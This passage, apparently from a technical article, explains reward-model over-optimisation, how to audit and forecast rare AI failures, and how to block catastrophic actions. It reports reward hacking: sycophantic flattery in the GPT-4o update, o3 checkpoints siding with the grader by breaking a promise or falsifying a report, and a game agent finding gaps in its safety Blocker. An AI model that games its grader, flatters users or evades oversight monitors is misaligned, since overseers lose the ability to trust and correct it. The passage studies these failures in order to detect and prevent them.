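The score overstates quality, but quality still rises with it. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has a score of 4.6 and a quality of 2.3. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls.

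Large errors at the top of the scale can. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick, such as an invented citation. Its true quality is −1, but the judge gives it a 7, which is higher than almost anything else gets:

| Responses to choose from | Judge's average score | Chance of picking a trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 9.5% | 1.5 |
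| 1,000 | 6.1 | 63% | 0.2 |

The judge is the same in every row. An audit of 200 ordinary responses would have an 82% chance of containing no tricks, so the auditors would probably have no warning of the result in the last row.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formulas

Researchers measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to compare amounts of optimisation. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the outputs $y$ that the new policy produces. If each of those outputs is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 *nats*. For best-of-n, the divergence is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000.

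Human labels would have been too expensive for the number of measurements that Gao and colleagues needed, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the large one's score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the large model's score followed

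$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model, and $\beta$ was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

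The formulas give a developer's margin for error. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and disappears at 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve is quite flat near the top, so a run that reaches twice the best divergence keeps 92% of the maximum gain.

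Reinforcement learning, however, needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a safe divergence limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

### How the number of labels matters

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons led to higher peaks and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't. The threshold isn't universal, since Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons. Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons.

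*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed the general shape of the curves. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Policies often exploit a preference for long answers, but correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

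Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the number of labels. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and may diverge by at most $K$ nats can gain no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given request. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above average. Going from 1,000 relevant responses to 10,000 raises the ceiling from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations, or about 15%.

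The divergence allowed, $K$, should therefore increase by the same amount as $\ln M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-n, that means choosing from ten times as many responses. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so a developer can use this rule to adjust a limit that already works, but not to set the first one.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

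The theory assumes a reward model that makes ideal use of its labels. Optimising against such a model would make quality level off rather than fall. Real reward models also give confident scores to outputs unlike any in their training data, and Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs from the starting policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why a good result on this test guarantees little about the trained policy.

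Suppose the starting policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge scores it 1 out of 1. Every other response is worth 0.5, and the judge scores those correctly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The unusual response may really be worth 1, or it may be worth 0.
2. If it is worth 0, the judge's average squared error is 1/10,000, because the mistake is so rare. A developer who knows only that the error is no larger than this can't rule out either possibility.
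3. A policy that always gives the response loses 0.5 if it is worthless. A policy that never gives it loses 0.5 if it is perfect.
4. A policy that gives it half the time loses 0.25 either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

The general result uses the *coverage* $C$ of a target policy, which is the average factor by which it raises the probability of the responses it gives. Coverage is 10,000 for a policy that always gives the unusual response. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the judge's average squared error on the starting policy's responses, then for any method and any achievable coverage of at least 16 there are cases where the loss is at least

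$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, this is again 0.25, although the judge's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The result describes the worst case and assumes that the developer knows nothing else about where the judge errs. A real judge may happen to be right about the rare responses that matter. But a test on the old responses can establish less as the policy moves further from its starting point.

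Training also magnifies the reward model's errors, which is why *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) objects to judging reward models by ordinary prediction error. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the output's score, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If $\tau$ is 0.1, overrating an output by 0.5 makes it 148 times as likely, relative to the other outputs, as it should be.

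*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the reward model can't represent human judgment exactly, even unlimited labels on the starting policy's outputs may not lead to the best policy.

For example, people might prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones after that, while the reward model can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and score. If the starting policy writes 100 to 300 words, every label favors the longer answer, so the reward model learns a rising line. The policy then learns to write 800 words. Another million labels on short answers wouldn't correct the reward model, but labels on the new, long answers would change the line.

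### When a penalty for drift fails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to outputs that the judge scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in some circumstances it doesn't. They treat the judge's score as the sum of true quality $V$ and error $X$, and ask how fast extreme errors become rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

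$$e^{at}\,P(X>t)\to\infty \quad \text{for every } a>0$$

A bell curve is *light-tailed*, because its extreme values become rare much faster.

Suppose the starting policy's chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy behaves almost exactly like the old one, but scores above 100 once in 100 outputs instead of once in a million. This raises its average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the old policy. If it instead scores above 10,000 once in 10,000 outputs, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats. By making the high scores rarer and more extreme, a policy can achieve any average score with almost no divergence. If the extreme scores come from scoring errors, true quality hardly changes.

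The KL penalty on this policy would be very small, and human checks could also miss its extreme outputs. A random sample of 500 outputs would have a 95% chance of containing none of them.

The result requires that the score be heavy-tailed with a finite average under the starting policy, and that true quality be light-tailed. It doesn't require error and quality to be independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't prove that training will find them.

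With a bell curve, the same strategy requires more KL divergence as the scores get more extreme. Scores above 10 in a tenth of outputs require about 5 nats, and scores above 100 in a hundredth of outputs require about 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can then raise true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper bound, and the score's distribution is continuous.

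Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the judge makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but they are large enough that nearly all the highest scores go to these outputs. Selecting for higher scores therefore can't raise average quality to more than one standard deviation above where it started.

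Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because errors and quality were related. A bounded score, such as a pass or a mark out of 100, also rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But bounding the score can do harm, because a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

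### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of what went wrong. The company had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

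The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update because users in the trial liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

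The user trial wasn't an independent check on the new reward signal, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. OpenAI says such trials also look at those kinds of ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. The expert testers were more independent, but they had only a general impression to compare with the figures.

Experts could have quantified that impression by marking sycophantic replies in small random samples from the old and new models. About 430 replies from each would have given an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the sycophancy rate from 5% to 10%, but someone would first have had to think of measuring it.

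The case is weaker evidence about how over-optimisation develops during training, because OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements from different stages of training. It does show that changing the judge can be as harmful as training too long against the same one. OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measured results look good.

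### Models that side with the grader

A policy may learn something more general than a single trick, namely to work out what its grader rewards and do that. While the grader rewards what the developers want, such a policy behaves just like one that follows their wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this procedure:

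1. A language model writes thousands of memos, articles and other documents. They state that OpenAI's grader prefers one thing, such as single quotation marks in code, and that users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks. If each tends to follow the preference that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is siding with the grader.

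They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on matters of style. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents pitted users against OpenAI's leaders, the results changed little over the run.

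The results were more worrying when the conflict was about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. When the preferences were swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

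Later checkpoints might simply have remembered the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient. They had also tested the method on models they had trained to favour a particular party, and it usually identified that party. But the o3 evidence comes from a single run, and its checkpoints aren't the model OpenAI released.

A policy of this kind makes human checks harder to interpret. Experts may find nothing wrong with its training outputs because the grader currently rewards good behaviour, but this is weak evidence of what the policy would do if the grader changed or disappeared. Learning to exploit one judge may also strengthen a model's general tendency to follow graders' preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tests. On one coding habit, it shifted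 towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

### Remedies and their cost in labels

The most direct remedy is to label outputs from the current policy and retrain the judge on them, as in Ye and Benton's relabelling loop. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by extending their formula to $k$ rounds, each covering an equal part of the total distance $d$:

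$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

A single round gains at most $\beta d$, where $d$ is the distance at which the gain peaks. Over the same total distance, $k$ rounds add a further $\ln k$ times that gain, so two rounds add 69% and four add 139%. If every round needs as many labels as the first, each doubling of the number of labels adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. New labels also don't reduce the part of the judge's overestimate that comes from ordinary noise.

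If collecting enough fresh labels for retraining is too expensive, the developer can use a smaller number to decide when to stop training. Experts label a random sample of outputs from each of several checkpoints, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint. At a pass rate of about 60%, comparing two samples of 100 labels each gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 20 percentage points. With 400 labels in each sample, the same is true of a fall of about ten points. The reinforcement learning curve is flat near its peak, so noticing the fall late may lower average quality only slightly, but a rare and serious failure could become more common in the meantime.

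Checking more often also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of signalling a fall that hasn't happened, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The developer can reduce this risk by labelling a second sample before ending the run.

A developer can limit divergence without labels during training, but needs some labels to choose the limit. In most of Gao and colleagues' experiments with a KL penalty, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better quality for the same divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

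Huang and colleagues use a penalty that is much harsher than KL divergence on policies that make rare outputs common. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the average for KL divergence, but as 1,000 in the average for this penalty. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of responses grew, whereas with the harsher penalty it levelled off.

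A developer can make better use of existing labels by training an *ensemble*, which is several reward models trained on the same labels from different starting values. The developer then uses their lowest score, or lowers the average where they disagree. If a trick has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of five models, it fools all five only 0.03% of the time. But because the models learn from the same labels, they may all miss the same trick, much as Kohli's nine judges shared their mistakes. Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

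Ackermann and colleagues also use only existing labels. They retrain the reward model from time to time, giving more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy would be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}$$

If both responses in an old comparison have become ten times as likely under the current policy, the comparison counts 100 times as much. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this weighting led to better policies than standard training. But a few comparisons can end up with most of the weight. If 100 out of 10,000 carry nearly all of it, the reward model is in effect learning from 100 labels. Weighting also can't teach the reward model about a trick that appears in none of the old responses.

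### Using old labels to measure a new policy

If a developer estimates the judge's error rates once and keeps using those old labels to correct the judge's pass rate for every later policy, the corrected rates can be misleading. Fiedler tested the equivalent shortcut between models, using one set of labels to correct a judge's scores for both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

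| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates from one shared set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates from a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same correction to both models gave a worse result than applying none. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could fit both. Using a separate set for each model takes twice as many labels. Even then, one method gave an interval too wide to be useful, and the other correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

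Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ between the models before sharing labels, but sharing labels can still distort the comparison when the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ was within the margin of error and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

A judge's error rates can differ between two checkpoints of the same policy. Suppose 60% of rollouts are good at first, and the judge passes all of them and a quarter of the bad ones. Later, the policy has learned to exploit the judge, which now passes half of the bad rollouts as well as all the good ones, and only 55% of rollouts are good. The judge's pass rate has risen from 70% to 77.5%. If the developer corrects the new pass rate using the old error rates, they estimate that 70% of rollouts are good, an apparent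 improvement of ten points when the true share has fallen by five.

Having experts label new rollouts would reveal the change. In a random sample of 100, they would reject about 45. The judge would have passed about 22 of those, twice as many as expected from the old error rates.

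## Rare and irreversible failures

With a hundred expert labels, a developer can detect that a judge now passes half of the bad rollouts instead of a quarter, but those labels will almost never include a failure that happens once in 10,000 rollouts. This hardly matters if good average behaviour is enough. If a single failure can do serious harm, the developer needs far more checks, and if the harm is permanent, checking afterwards is too late.

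### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose experts check $n$ randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the policy fails at a rate $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -3.00$. For small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

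$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of $p$ takes about $3/p$ clean checks, a rule statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 clean checks, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

Experts don't always recognise a failure when they see one. If they recognise a share $d$ of the failures in front of them, each check reveals a failure with probability $dp$ instead of $p$, and the upper limit rises to $3/(dn)$. The number of clean checks needed rises in the same proportion:

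| Failure rate to rule out | Experts recognise every failure | Experts recognise 80% | Experts recognise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.75 million | 6 million |

At 20 minutes per check, experts who recognise every failure would need 100 hours to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 10,000 hours to rule out 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person.

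These figures assume that the experts find no failures in the sample, which often won't happen even if the policy is good enough. A policy that fails at half the rate the developer wants to rule out has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass about three times in four, it has to fail at a tenth of that rate. If the experts find one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, and if they find two it is $6.3/n$. A developer who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and allow for one failure in the sample therefore needs about 47,000 checks.

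Multiplying the upper limit by the number of uses gives the number of failures that a clean audit leaves possible:

| Clean checks | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures possible in 100,000 uses | Failures possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The true number may be zero, but the sample can't show that. To bring the limit down to one expected failure, the developer needs three times as many clean checks as there will be uses. Sampling is no better at finding a single bad case in a finished batch. If exactly one of 100,000 rollouts is bad, experts have to read 95,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

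### Sampling what the judge has passed

A judge can direct the experts to the cases most likely to be failures. Suppose a training run produces a million rollouts, of which 100 are seriously bad. The judge flags 10,000 as suspicious, including 90 of the bad ones, and passes the other 990,000. The developer can afford 3,000 expert labels.

If the experts spread their labels at random over the whole million rollouts, they will find 0.3 bad ones on average, and there is a 74% chance that they will find none. If they instead label 2,000 flagged rollouts and 1,000 passed ones, they will find about 18, nearly all of them flagged. The second method is better for finding failures, whether the developer wants to fix their causes or retrain the judge.

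But it gives a weaker guarantee. The 1,000 passed rollouts that are checked will almost certainly come back clean, but the failure rate among all passed rollouts could still be as high as 0.3%, or 2,970 bad rollouts. If all 3,000 labels had gone to randomly chosen rollouts and come back clean, the limit for the whole million would have been 1,000 bad rollouts.

The 18 failures in the flagged pile don't lower the upper limit on how many failures the passed pile could contain. A judge that catches 90 of 100 failures and one that catches 90 of 3,000 can produce identical flagged piles, and only random checks of the passed pile can distinguish them. To show that the judge has passed no more than 100 bad rollouts, experts would have to check about 30,000 passed rollouts and find no failures.

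The developer could instead test the judge on known failures. If the judge flags 90 of 100 planted failures, it has probably missed about a tenth of the real ones too, which here would be ten. This takes far fewer labels but assumes that the planted failures are as easy to catch as the real ones. The developer can plant only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, while training reinforces whatever the judge overlooks.

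#### The elusion test

Lawyers have a standard procedure for the same problem. Parties to a lawsuit have to hand over relevant documents, and they often search millions of files by keyword or with a trained classifier. The files that the search leaves out, and any that reviewers reject, form the *null set*. *Elusion* is the share of the null set that is relevant, and lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample. In the training loop, elusion corresponds to the share of passed rollouts that are bad.

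In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a case about the price of a drug, both sides had agreed to search for documents by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted to check a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search did not return. The drug company wanted to look further only if the other side had reason to believe that documents were missing. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sided with the plaintiffs. It reasoned that every search misses some relevant documents and that sampling shows how many. The company had offered no evidence that the work would be too expensive.

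The plaintiffs asked for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. If about half of the documents might be relevant, that takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on the number 2,399, which comes from this calculation. A margin of two percentage points either way is of little use for documents that occur at a rate of 0.1%. The rule of three is more informative, since finding none of them in a sample of 2,400 puts the upper limit on their rate at 0.125%.

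Even a very low miss rate can leave many relevant documents unfound in a large set, as the 2023 patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* showed. After Deal Genius repeated its search and produced 54 documents, it checked 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. But 0.08% of the null set is about 490 documents, nine times the number produced. Favro, the court's special master, noted that parties may agree to stop at a benchmark such as 2%, which here would have allowed about 11,800 missed documents. Where the null set is large and relevant documents are scarce, however, it may make sense to keep searching despite a low rate. One additional search had already found 28 relevant documents. Favro ordered the company to review the results of another and concluded that further testing was warranted.

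*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators exaggerate how precisely a sample can measure *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. In the Deal Genius figures, the 95% interval for elusion is narrow, from 0.01% to 0.30%, but it corresponds to anywhere from 60 to 1,780 missed documents. If the search had found only the 54 documents, its recall could have been anywhere from 3% to 47%. A developer who finds two bad rollouts in a sample of those the judge passed will be just as uncertain about what share of the failures the judge catches.

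Repeating the test until the result is clean is also risky. Reviewers often stop if a sample of the null set contains nothing relevant, and otherwise use the sample to improve the search and then draw another. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that this procedure is biased because it tends to stop on a lucky sample. Suppose 1% of the rollouts that a judge passes are bad, and retraining the judge doesn't change that rate. Each new sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no bad rollouts, so the chance of getting at least one such sample in ten rounds is 40%. A developer who plans up to ten tests can avoid this by allowing each one a 0.5% risk of error instead of 5%, which raises the sample size from 300 to about 530.

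Unlike the documents lawyers search in litigation, a policy changes during training, so finding no failures in a sample from an earlier checkpoint is weak evidence about the current one.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three uses only one fact about each output, which is whether it was a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question. The forecast works like this:

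1. The researchers draw a sample of requests, perhaps 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each one.
2. They convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for more dangerous requests.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. They extend the line to requests too rare to appear in the sample.

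The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that $-\ln p$ for the most dangerous request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability $p$ is 1 in 22,000 for the worst request in 100 and 1 in 1,100 for the worst in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 10 to 7, which is a factor of 0.7. Two more tenfold increases take it to 4.9 and then 3.4, so the worst request in 10,000 should succeed about once in 134 attempts and the worst in 100,000 about once in 31.

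Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error for a safety decision, but checking 900 outputs and finding no failures would not have produced a forecast.

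They also tried the method on 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants, to see which would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

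The method assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the sample. People who adapt their attacks to the model's responses would violate this assumption. Because the line is fitted to only ten scores, an unlucky sample can change its slope, and a small sample may not reach the region where the straight line holds. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas a popular model may receive billions.

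Human experts couldn't label enough responses for such a forecast. In the most realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests, at least a million in all, and used a program to search them for a keyword. If an automated judge fails to recognise some kind of harmful response, it will give every request an elicitation probability of zero for that kind, and the forecast will be zero too. The method can forecast failures on rarer requests if the judge can recognise them, but experts still have to check a random sample of the responses the judge passes.

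*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to calculate the chance that at least one of $n$ future requests will exceed a chosen danger level. If a share $q$ of requests exceeds that level, the chance is $1-(1-q)^n$. For example, if one request in 100,000 exceeds it on average, the chance that at least one of the next 100,000 requests will do so is 63%.

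### Failures that cannot be undone

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* divides the problem of making AI systems behave as intended into two parts, low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. When stakes are low, the developer doesn't have to anticipate difficult cases, because the system can learn from them as they arise. If conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but new labels reveal the problem and retraining corrects it. The total loss from each episode is at most the largest loss from one decision multiplied by the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect.

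Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 decisions between updates, and its worst mistake takes an engineer an hour to fix. Even if a change in the work makes 5% of its decisions wrong, the company loses at most 500 hours before it can retrain the agent. If the agent can also erase the company's only copy of its customer records, one decision may do more harm than all the others together, and retraining won't bring the records back. With a backup, the same mistake would be low-stakes. Christiano's condition is much more demanding for AI in general, because it requires that no system be able to corrupt its own training quickly or seize control of resources from people before they can correct it.

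Christiano starts with the low-stakes half of the problem partly because it has a clear definition, while it is less clear how to formulate the problem of catastrophes. Unlike a low-stakes error, a catastrophic action has to be stopped before it takes effect, which random review rarely does. Either something has to check every action that might be catastrophic, or the system has to recognise when it should request a check.

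#### Blocking catastrophes in video games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could check every action for a few hours and then hand over to a classifier. The researchers defined one outcome as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. A player could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

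For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to avoid letting catastrophic actions through, even if that meant blocking some safe ones. The Blocker replaced the person while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

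In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes.

*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could die in more ways. Oversight cut deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but did not eliminate them. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and score more points, so it was rewarded for finding gaps in the Blocker. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent rarely died until about 16 million frames into training. It then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without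 oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, and retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In *Pong*, this happened because the network gradually forgot how bad the catastrophes were and relearned it only by causing more. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

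Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as the time per frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For *Pong*, this gives

$$0.8\ \text{seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

The figure is small because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the *Pong* agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames. An overseer who started with such an agent would have had to watch continuously for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the dangerous ledges, and the estimated watching time is at least a year.

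Overseeing a safer agent this way takes more human time, because the overseer has to watch more ordinary play to see each catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting an agent seek out catastrophes in a simulation, where they do no harm, or calling on the overseer only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. The method for deciding when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

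#### Asking for help before acting

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In the paper's model, the agent faces $T$ decisions, and before each one it can ask the mentor to show it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ decisions is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. The aim is to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of decisions.

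Their main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice about one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in case $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's choice, then

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

where $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two cases and $L$ is a constant.

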